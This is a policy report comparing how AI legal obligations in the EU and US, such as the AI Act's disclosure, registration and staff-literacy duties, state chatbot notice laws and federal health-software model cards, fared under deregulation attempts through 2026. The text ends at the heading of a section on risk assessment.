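# Which AI obligations survive deregulation: the record in the European Union and the United States

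## What kinds of AI obligation are there, and what counts as surviving?

An AI obligation is a legal duty on whoever builds, sells or uses artificial intelligence. It may require a company to publish information, train its staff, submit to an outside check, or keep certain systems off the market. The European Union put a wide range of these duties into one statute, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which it adopted in June 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent. Its duties come mainly from state legislatures, especially those of Colorado, California, New York and Illinois.

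Since the start of 2025, governments on both sides of the Atlantic have tried to roll back some of these rules. In Europe, this is part of a general campaign against red tape. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces that campaign to two reports on the European economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a November 2024 declaration that called for a "simplification revolution". The European Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments, called omnibuses, on subjects as far from AI as chemicals and farming. In the United States, the administration's stated aim is technological dominance, which it has pursued through deregulation and federal override of state rules, according to *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026).

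A duty is durable if it stays legally binding, with its content largely intact, after a serious attempt to remove or weaken it. An attempt is serious if someone with power over the law takes a formal step against the duty, such as a legislative proposal, a veto or a lawsuit, rather than just giving a hostile speech.

### Six types of obligation

Nearly everything that AI laws demand of companies falls under one of six heads.

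- Disclosure: telling the public, users or a regulator something. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they govern and reduce the risks of their models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.
- Staff literacy: making sure that employees understand the AI they work with. Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), tells companies to support the "AI literacy" of their staff.
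- Risk assessment: studying possible harm and dealing with it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.
- Testing and audit: checking a system, or a company's conduct, against a standard. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
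- Incident reporting: telling the authorities when something has gone wrong. SB 53 applies this duty to "critical safety incidents", in the summary of the legislation tracker BillTrack50.
- Prohibition: refraining from a practice. Article 5 of the AI Act now bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

One law usually contains several types of obligation, and a legislature can drop some while keeping others. Colorado did so in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law built around notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that many safety and testing requirements were gone, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. Checking only whether Colorado still has an AI law would miss this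 change. The types also sometimes overlap. For example, a published safety plan is a disclosure, but writing an honest one requires assessing risks first.

### Who has to comply

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the full definitions. A software firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, the employer that buys and uses the tool is a deployer, and someone who uses a chatbot privately is neither.

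The heaviest European duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can fall into this category by serving a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or education. It can also do so by being a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I), such as a lift, or a safety component of one. Lawmakers can therefore release companies from these duties by narrowing a definition, without changing the duties themselves. For example, the 2026 amendments specify that software used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

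The newest American state laws focus on large models, large developers and large harms. They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) sets out for Illinois. The text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or by more than a billion dollars of damage. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a single death is a serious incident, and so is a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights. Two duties of the same type may therefore have little else in common.

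### How the laws change

In most fields, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law or an amendment. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament must then agree on a single text. Each settles its own position, and their negotiators meet with the Commission in informal talks called trilogues. The Council and Parliament must both formally approve any deal, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

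The AI Omnibus, the regulation that amends the AI Act, took this route quickly. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the deal to 7 May 2026. Negotiators had tried and failed to reach a deal in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

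The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin once it confirmed that the necessary technical standards were ready, with a delay of up to 16 months, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) describes. The final version instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Because a Commission proposal can change in this way, it is good evidence of what came under attack but not of what the law now requires.

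In the United States, Congress makes federal statutes and each state makes its own, which the governor may sign or veto. A president can also issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies and can be revoked by the next president. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*.

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal scheme. A federal floor is milder because it sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state rules in place. In mid-2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues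 Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). An executive order that December directed agencies to work on lawsuits, guidance and conditions on federal money. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out that the order did not itself invalidate any state law.

Congress has since taken up the subject again. One Republican and one Democratic member of the House drafted a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The administration meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

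States have also revised AI bills that failed. California's governor vetoed a first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 grew out of it. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, describes this history.

| Date | Process | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | States | Colorado adopts its AI Act | Broadband Breakfast |
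| 1 Aug 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | European Union |
| Sept 2024 | States | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | MultiState |
| 20 Jan 2025 | US federal | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | AI Governance Handbook |
| Mid-2025 | US federal | Senate removes the ten-year moratorium | Greenberg Traurig |
| 29 Sept 2025 | States | California's governor signs SB 53 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 19 Nov 2025 | EU | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus | Niestadt |
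| 11 Dec 2025 | US federal | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Baker Botts |
| 13 and 26 March 2026 | EU | Council, then Parliament, adopts a position | Niestadt |
| 20 March 2026 | US federal | White House proposes a single national standard | Broadband Breakfast |
| 7 May 2026 | EU | Negotiators agree on the omnibus | Niestadt |
| 14 May 2026 | States | Colorado's governor signs a replacement for the 2024 act | Broadband Breakfast |
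| 4 June 2026 | US federal | Press reports a House draft with three years of preemption | Roll Call |
| 1 July 2026 | US federal | Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a preemption theory | Broadband Breakfast |
| 6 July 2026 | States | Illinois's governor signs a frontier law with yearly audits | Levi and colleagues |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | AI Omnibus enters into force | European Union |
| 29 Sept 2026 | US federal | Trump and AI companies sign voluntary commitments | Arnold & Porter |
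| 19 Nov 2026 | US federal | A sponsor of the House bill calls for a federal floor | Broadband Breakfast |

### What can happen to a duty

Lawmakers who reopen a duty can keep, expand, narrow, delay or repeal it, make it voluntary, or restore it after an earlier cut. The AI Omnibus did most of these things at once, as a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) shows. The co-legislators delayed the high-risk duties for the listed uses, which were due in August 2026, by 16 months. They narrowed the literacy duty, so that a company must take measures but need not bring anyone to a given level. They expanded the prohibitions by adding the ban on intimate images, which the Commission had not proposed. They kept the original date for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission had also wanted to relax the test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias, but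 the co-legislators restored the strict necessity requirement in the final text.

Duties that lawmakers keep, expand or restore have survived, and those they repeal or make voluntary have not. Whether a narrowed duty has survived is a matter of judgment, but a reasonable test is whether a company that ignored the new version would still break the law in most of the situations the old version covered. A delayed duty is harder to classify. It has survived only provisionally, because its wording is intact but opponents have more time to attack it again before anyone has to comply.

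AI in machinery is hard to classify. The omnibus removed it from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and ordered the Commission to add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has not yet adopted that text, so it is unclear whether the duties have moved to another law or been reduced.

### On the books, applicable, enforced

Saying that a law "is in force" can mean three things. The weakest is that a legislature has adopted the duty and nobody has repealed it. Colorado's 2024 act met this test for about two years, but the state replaced it before its main duties had applied to anyone.

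A duty becomes applicable when its start date passes, which can be long after the law is passed. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier law in July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the yearly audit, begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the new European ban on intimate images, the gap ran from July to 2 December 2026. Even after the start date, a duty may not apply to everyone. High-risk systems already on the European market before their date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If one unit was sold before the date, later units of the same type and model also count as already on the market.

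Enforcement is the hardest test to meet because it requires an authority with legal powers and the will to use them. Niestadt lists the late designation of national authorities among the problems that held up the AI Act. At EU level, the omnibus strengthens the Commission's AI Office. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect premises, impose fines and charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. These powers make enforcement possible, but only inspections, decisions and fines would show that it is happening.

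### How much the evidence can bear

The cases are few. The EU has amended its AI Act once, federal attempts to override state AI laws have not yet produced a statute, and only a handful of states have passed laws with demanding duties. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) counts hundreds of state AI laws but adds that most set up measures such as study committees or place no mandate on developers or deployers, so their survival doesn't show whether an audit requirement or a ban would last. The period is also short, at less than two years from the revocation of Biden's order to December 2026, and several of the most contested duties have not yet begun to apply.

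The cases are also not independent. Illinois modelled its act on those of California and New York, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Their shared disclosure duty is therefore closer to one decision repeated twice than to three separate tests. The repetition is still some evidence, because Illinois copied the duty after the White House had ordered agencies to challenge state laws. The audit requirement, which Illinois added itself, is better evidence of what a legislature would add under that pressure.

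Some duties may also last only because nobody attacked them. The European duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI started on time, but that is little evidence of how it would fare under pressure unless somebody in the negotiations tried to remove it. A count of surviving duties also misses those that were never enacted. According to MultiState, the threat to withhold federal broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026.

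## Have duties to disclose survived?

Disclosure duties differ mainly in whom they are meant to inform. A notice that a chatbot is a machine is for its user. An entry in a public register is for regulators, journalists and researchers, while a technical fact sheet helps a hospital or a bank decide whether to buy a tool. Since 2025, lawmakers and agencies have reconsidered duties of each kind. Most still stand, though they often require less information than before.

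### What Article 50 requires

The main European duties to inform the public are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article covers four situations, with providers responsible for some and deployers for others, according to *AI Act Update*, a briefing from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

Under the simplest duty, anyone who provides a system that deals directly with people, such as a customer service chatbot, must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider can skip the notice where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences.

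The Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that a platform or a newsroom can detect that it is artificial. The mark need not be visible to people. Providers can attach metadata that records the file's origin, or embed a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words that a matching detector can find. A screenshot drops the metadata, and paraphrasing a text weakens its watermark. The Act allows for such failures by requiring marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the user's input.

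Deployers are responsible for the labels that people can see. A company that publishes a deepfake, meaning artificial images, sound or video that someone could mistake for a record of real people or events, must disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical or fictional, the deployer may disclose this without spoiling the work, for example in the credits. Deployers must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception will cover most newspapers that use AI to draft articles.

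The last duty applies to deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by their physical features. A shop that uses cameras to guess its customers' moods has to tell them. In all four situations, the information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction or exposure. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The delay to marking

The AI Omnibus changed the start date of only one of these duties, marking, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a six-month grace period for those systems. Parliament asked for three months, and the final text set four, ending on 2 December 2026. The European Union says in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, that the extra time lets providers adapt "without disrupting the market". Marking alone probably got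 a delay because it can require re-engineering the product, while a chatbot notice needs only a line of text.

Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August had to comply from that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An image generator launched in September therefore had to mark its output at once, while one launched in June had until December. That extra time was brief, whereas most older high-risk systems received an open-ended reprieve. The Commission had asked to delay the marking duty rather than remove it, and it got a shorter delay than it wanted. The duty has survived, and every generator on the European market now has to mark its output, regardless of when it launched.

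The standard for adequate marking could become stricter or looser in practice without any further change to the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Cobalt, notes that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that a voluntary code of practice on marking exists. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes, on the ground that they have limited legal effect. Following one does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission must instead assess whether following the code satisfies the marking and labelling duties, and it may set common rules itself if it finds the code inadequate.

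By 5 December 2026 the duty had covered newer systems for four months and older ones for three days, too short a time for a pattern of compliance or enforcement to form. Under the omnibus, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises most systems that companies have built on their own general-purpose models, including the best-known chatbots and image generators. The slow appointment of national authorities should therefore matter less for this duty than for others.

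### The register that the Commission tried to cut

The Commission went further on registration, proposing to delete the requirement for systems that providers themselves exempt from the high-risk category. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. Under Article 6(3), a hiring tool or other Annex III system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task like converting CVs to a common format. The provider makes this judgment itself, but Article 49(2) requires it to register the system before putting it on the market. Without that entry, outsiders would have no easy way to learn which companies had exempted themselves from the Act's heaviest duties.

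In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the deletion in a joint opinion. They warned that it would weaken accountability and give providers an incentive to claim the exemption when they should not.

The Council and Parliament both restored the registration duty, and the final text keeps it in a shorter form. In recital 22 the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but adds that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Under the omnibus, providers no longer have to give a short summary of why they consider a system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. They must still give their identity, the system's name and intended purpose, whether it is currently on the market, and which condition of the exemption they rely on.

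The summary was short, but its removal is a significant loss. A journalist will be able to see that a company claims its hiring tool does only a narrow procedural task, but not the company's reasons. Regulators lose much less, because the provider still has to document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for it. The duty is narrower but has clearly survived, since every provider that had to register before still has to.

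The registration duty has yet to take practical effect, however. The omnibus postponed the high-risk classification rules on which the registration article depends, though not the article itself, so few providers are likely to register before December 2027.

### Chatbot notices in the American states

In the United States, duties to inform users have come mostly from the states. Since 2019, California has forbidden anyone to pass off a bot as a person to sell something or influence a vote. Utah went further in March 2024 with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (S.B. 149). An ordinary business that used generative AI to deal with consumers had to disclose this if a consumer asked. Someone in a licensed occupation, such as a doctor, had to disclose it prominently at the start of the exchange, even if no one asked.

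A year later the legislature narrowed both rules through S.B. 226. A business now has to answer only a "clear and unambiguous" request. People in licensed occupations have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive data or advice on which someone might base a medical, legal or financial decision. Under a new safe harbour, the state will not penalise a company whose system identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

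The narrowing changed little for ordinary businesses, since consumers can ask plainly whether they are dealing with AI. Licensed occupations no longer have to disclose AI use in routine exchanges, such as answering a question about opening hours. The same legislature also passed S.B. 332, which extended the act's expiry date from May 2025 to July 2027. The safe harbour may lead to more disclosure than the narrowed rules require, because displaying a permanent notice is simpler than teaching a chatbot to recognise when a consumer is unambiguously asking whether it is AI.

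Other chatbot laws followed in 2025, and they have more specific targets.

| Law | Adopted | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah H.B. 452 | March 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever a user asks |
| New York's AI companion law | May 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours while it continues |
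| Maine LD 1727 | June 2025 | Businesses that use chatbots in trade | When a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, with reminders every three hours for users known to be minors |

Only Maine's law resembles Utah's original rule, which covered businesses in general. The other three cover chatbots that people confide in, and they go beyond Article 50 by requiring operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI, even if they have already been told. New York and California also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California lets people injured by a violation sue the operator, so enforcement of its notice requirement does not depend only on a regulator choosing to act.

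These laws are new, so they are weak evidence that disclosure duties last. They show that legislatures were willing to add user notices even when the political climate was hostile to AI regulation. Maine adopted its law while the ten-year moratorium was before Congress, and California followed a few months after the Senate removed the moratorium. Colorado's 2026 notices about automated decisions are further evidence of this willingness.

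### Model cards for health software

The clearest loss is a federal rule about software in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In January 2024 ONC issued a rule requiring developers of certified products to explain the AI in their software.

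The duty took effect a year later. Developers whose certified software included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of readmission to hospital, had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. ONC calls this disclosure a model card.

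In December 2025 ONC proposed eliminating 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). One of the revisions would remove the model card requirement. ONC argued that the cards lacked demonstrated clinical utility and that dropping them fitted the White House's deregulatory approach to AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

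The final rule, known as HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. By then ONC had retreated on much of the package. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC eliminated 14 criteria rather than 34 and put off decisions on information blocking, meaning practices that obstruct the exchange of health data. ONC still went ahead with ending the model card duty, which expires on 28 December 2026 together with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

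The official estimate of the savings is $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That sum covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule as a whole is meant to relieve developers of unnecessary requirements and make it easier for new competitors to enter the market.

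In its case for removing the model cards, ONC relied heavily on the claim that clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients. It also said that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and it considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards had always been mainly for the hospital staff who govern, buy and check AI tools, rather than for clinicians at the bedside. Those staff could use a card to question a vendor before a purchase, and later to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did.

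That reply is persuasive. A purchasing committee that reads a card once and rejects a bad tool protects every patient the hospital would have used the tool on, even if no doctor opens the card. Low use at the bedside is therefore poor evidence that the cards were useless. ONC's point about other regulators is also incomplete. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for them. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system may well get it, but a small one has little leverage over a major vendor.

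This repeal is also more informative than Colorado's, because the duty had applied to developers for almost two years. It was repealed even though they had presumably already paid much of the cost of setting up compliance.

### Short notices and long documents

These cases partly support the idea that short, cheap notices to users last, while long technical documents for professional buyers do not. The model card, the longest and most specialised of the disclosures, is the only one that a government has abolished outright. No legislature has repealed a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

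There are substantial exceptions, though. Marking is technical, takes engineering work and is invisible to most users, yet it took effect at most four months late. California's published frontier safety plans are also long and specialised, but the law still requires them. Utah also cut back a duty to give a notice that takes only one sentence.

The procedure probably mattered at least as much as the length or the audience. ONC had created the model card by regulation and could withdraw it the same way, after a round of public comment that went against it. To delete the registration duty, the Commission needed both the Council and Parliament to agree, and neither did. If a statute had required the model card, ONC could not have removed it alone, though it might still have been repealed.

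The cases better support the narrower conclusion that lawmakers trim disclosure duties more readily than they abolish them. The European register and the Utah notice both lost content, but the duty to disclose stayed. The register no longer includes the provider's reasoning, which an outsider would most need to challenge a doubtful claim.

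## Has the duty to train staff in AI survived?

The duty to train staff came closer to repeal than the European register did. The Council and Parliament both wanted to keep the register, but on training the Council sided with the Commission, and only Parliament insisted on a binding duty. Parliament secured a binding duty, but its wording is weaker than before.

Article 4 of the AI Act imposes the duty on every provider and deployer, whether or not their systems are high-risk. The duty concerns "AI literacy", meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. A bank whose clerks draft letters with a chatbot has to comply, and so does the chatbot's developer. The duty also covers non-employees who operate AI on a company's behalf, such as contractors.

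### How the wording changed

The 2024 text required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy, as quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed shifting the duty to governments and itself, and they would only have to encourage companies to act. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document from May 2026, sets out each institution's version.

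| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of literacy |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council position, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to ensure a sufficient level, within their roles and responsibilities |
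| Parliament position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy, with no guarantee of anyone's level |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy, with no guarantee of anyone's level |

The final wording is almost identical to Parliament's, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. But Parliament had wanted the Commission to issue compliance guidance and promote AI literacy among the general population. Instead, the Commission must publish practical examples for companies, and a board of national representatives will adopt recommendations for governments and the Commission.

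However, Parliament's own position had already dropped the "sufficient level" from the 2024 wording, so the negotiators were choosing between a weaker duty and none. If the talks had collapsed, the original text would have stayed in place.

### Duties of result and duties of means

Lawyers distinguish between a duty of result and a duty of means. A person breaks a duty of result by failing to achieve the outcome, like a courier who loses a parcel. A duty of means requires only a proper effort, so a doctor who treats a patient competently has met it even if the patient does not recover. An authority enforcing a duty of result need only show that the outcome is missing, while one enforcing a duty of means must show that the effort was inadequate.

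The 2024 text required companies to take measures, to their best extent, to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and an authority could judge a company's effort against that level. The new text has no such target and states that companies need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a software vendor's blog post, describes the amendment as a move from result to effort. This overstates the change, because the old duty was already closer to one of effort. According to Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*, the Commission had also advised companies that they did not have to measure what their employees knew.

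The amendment also removed the phrase "to their best extent". Under that wording, a company that tried hard and failed was excused, but a company with ample resources had to make a serious effort. A large bank, for example, could hardly have met that standard by showing staff a ten-minute video. The bank must now take measures, but the law does not specify how much effort is enough.

Companies still have to consider their staff's knowledge, experience and education, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. Someone who uses AI to screen benefit claims therefore needs different training from someone who uses it to translate menus.

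### The arguments for and against the duty

The European Union gives its official reasons for the change in recital 8. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of company, and data indicated that the duty added to compliance costs, especially for smaller firms. The recital also calls literacy "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

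The Commission first used most of this reasoning in its proposal, to argue for removing the duty altogether. The negotiators cut one claim, that a duty on all companies was ineffective. The recital cites no figures for the burden on small firms, so it is hard to tell how much the amendment will save them.

Small businesses' main complaint about the AI Act was that they had to comply before they knew what it required. Petri Salminen, president of the small business association SMEunited, said that small firms needed clear rules and suitable tools before they started work on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). He was welcoming the delay to other parts of the Act, but the complaint also fits Article 4, because a small firm had no simple way of knowing when its staff had learned enough.

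In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Germany said that the Article 4 duty had caused "too many uncertainties among businesses". It wanted to replace the legal duty with practical guidelines, free online courses and a recital on the importance of AI literacy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, the Commission had another aim, which was to avoid overlap with the separate rules on staff competence for high-risk systems.

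Slovenia and Estonia defended a binding duty in the same document. Slovenia argued that everyone who works with AI should have a basic understanding of how it works, its limits and its possible effects on human rights. It agreed that governments should help companies, but said this help should not replace a clear obligation. Estonia considered AI skills necessary for competitiveness and proposed extra support for small firms, so that the duty need not be the same for everyone. Portugal warned that leaving the matter to member states could produce different standards across the EU.

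The defenders had the better argument about overlap. The competence rules for high-risk systems do not cover an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot or relies on an invented legal citation, and those rules had not started to apply. Germany had a point about uncertainty, since "sufficient" is vague, but the new text still leaves companies to guess how much support is enough. The practical examples that the Commission must now publish could help more than the new wording, and it could have published them without amending the law.

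### A hiring tool in a 50-person firm

Take a company with 50 employees that uses software to rank job applicants. Two recruiters work with the rankings, and a manager reads them before deciding whom to interview. The company is a deployer, so Article 4 has applied to it since February 2025.

Until July 2026, the company had to do its best to give all three people a sufficient level of AI literacy. A sensible course would have taught them what the score measures, how it can disadvantage some groups, and when to overrule it. The company needed some reason to think the training was good enough for the task, though it did not have to hold an exam. Suppose a recruiter finished the course still believing that the score predicted job performance, when the software only compared CVs with the job advertisement. In principle, an authority could have argued that she did not understand the score well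 enough and that the company could have done more.

Now the company must take measures that support its staff's literacy, and the same course would be enough. The recruiter's mistake would not by itself show that the company had broken the law, but it could be evidence that the course was unsuitable, for instance if it covered chatbots in general but not ranking people. If the company gave its staff no training, guidance or other support, it would be in breach, as before.

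The amendment therefore helps companies that make a modest effort more than those that make none. Article 4 still covers the same companies and systems, and ignoring it is still illegal, so the duty has survived in a narrower form. But a token measure may now be enough to comply.

Because hiring is a high-risk use, the company will also face a stricter training requirement when the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Article 26(2) requires a deployer to assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Until that duty begins, the weakened Article 4 is the only training requirement the Act imposes on the company. The stricter requirement could start later than December 2027 if the exemption for older systems covers the company's software.

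### Who can enforce the duty

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market comply with EU law, gained the power to enforce Article 4 on 2 August 2026. In Germany the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, according to a guide for freelancers published by the site 9am.works. The guide quotes the Commission's updated advice that authorities "could impose penalties and other enforcement measures". The Commission also considers enforcement more likely when an incident results from a lack of training.

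The possible size of a penalty is less clear. MuchSkills notes that Article 99, the Act's article on fines, sets no maximum for breaches of Article 4. Any fine would therefore depend on national law, and a company could be fined in one country but not in another for the same failure. Portugal had complained in February that the proposed rewording left supervision and enforcement unclear.

No authority appears to have announced a penalty under Article 4 in the first four months. This is unsurprising, because the power is new and several countries appointed their authorities late. A lack of training is also hard to see from outside a company, so most cases will probably begin with a complaint about something else, such as a discriminatory hiring decision.

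Private parties, as well as regulators, may be able to enforce the duty. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* noted that this was possible even before August 2026. For example, a rejected job applicant suing under national law might cite the lack of staff training as evidence that the employer had been careless.

### A duty that already applied

Most of the duties that the omnibus postponed had not yet started, but that does not mean the EU took away nothing already in force. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, describes the amendments as "technical in their nature" and says that they preserve the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. Critics disputed that description of the package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's chamber of labour in Brussels, said that the Commission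 was using a procedure meant for minor technical changes to make far-reaching ones. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) likewise called the changes substantive and criticised the lack of a full impact assessment.

The critics are right about Article 4. Companies had been under the duty for almost 18 months when the EU weakened it, and the Commission had proposed to lift it from them entirely. Some had already acted. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes a collection of more than 40 literacy initiatives by companies and public bodies, which the Commission gathered between December 2024 and June 2025. The organisations volunteered, so they are unlikely to be typical, but their examples show that the duty was more than a future plan.

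Regulators never had the power to enforce the old wording. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they gained their powers, so no company faced a public penalty under the 2024 text for conduct before the change. That makes the practical loss smaller, but it also means nobody found out whether the stricter wording would have worked.

### Literacy policy in the United States

American federal policy also promotes AI literacy, but through education and public money. President Trump's order of April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, binds federal agencies but not employers. It created a White House task force and a national student competition. It also directed the education department to favour AI in its grants for teacher training, and the labour department to expand AI apprenticeships.

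Bills in Congress have taken a similar approach. The LIFT AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from 2025, proposed that the National Science Foundation fund AI literacy materials for schools. The closest federal counterpart to Article 4 is a 2022 law that requires AI training for officials who handle government purchasing, and it also imposes no training duty on private companies.

The Commission wanted a similar approach for Europe, in which governments would have encouraged and helped companies without requiring anything of them. The American approach has largely escaped the fight over deregulation because it imposes no duty on companies. It can also reach students and job seekers, whom Article 4 does not cover. But it does not guarantee that the people who operate a particular system will understand it. An American firm with the same hiring tool could send its recruiters on a publicly funded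 course, but no federal AI literacy rule requires it to. The firm would still be liable under discrimination law if it used the tool to discriminate.

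## Have duties to assess and manage risk survived?

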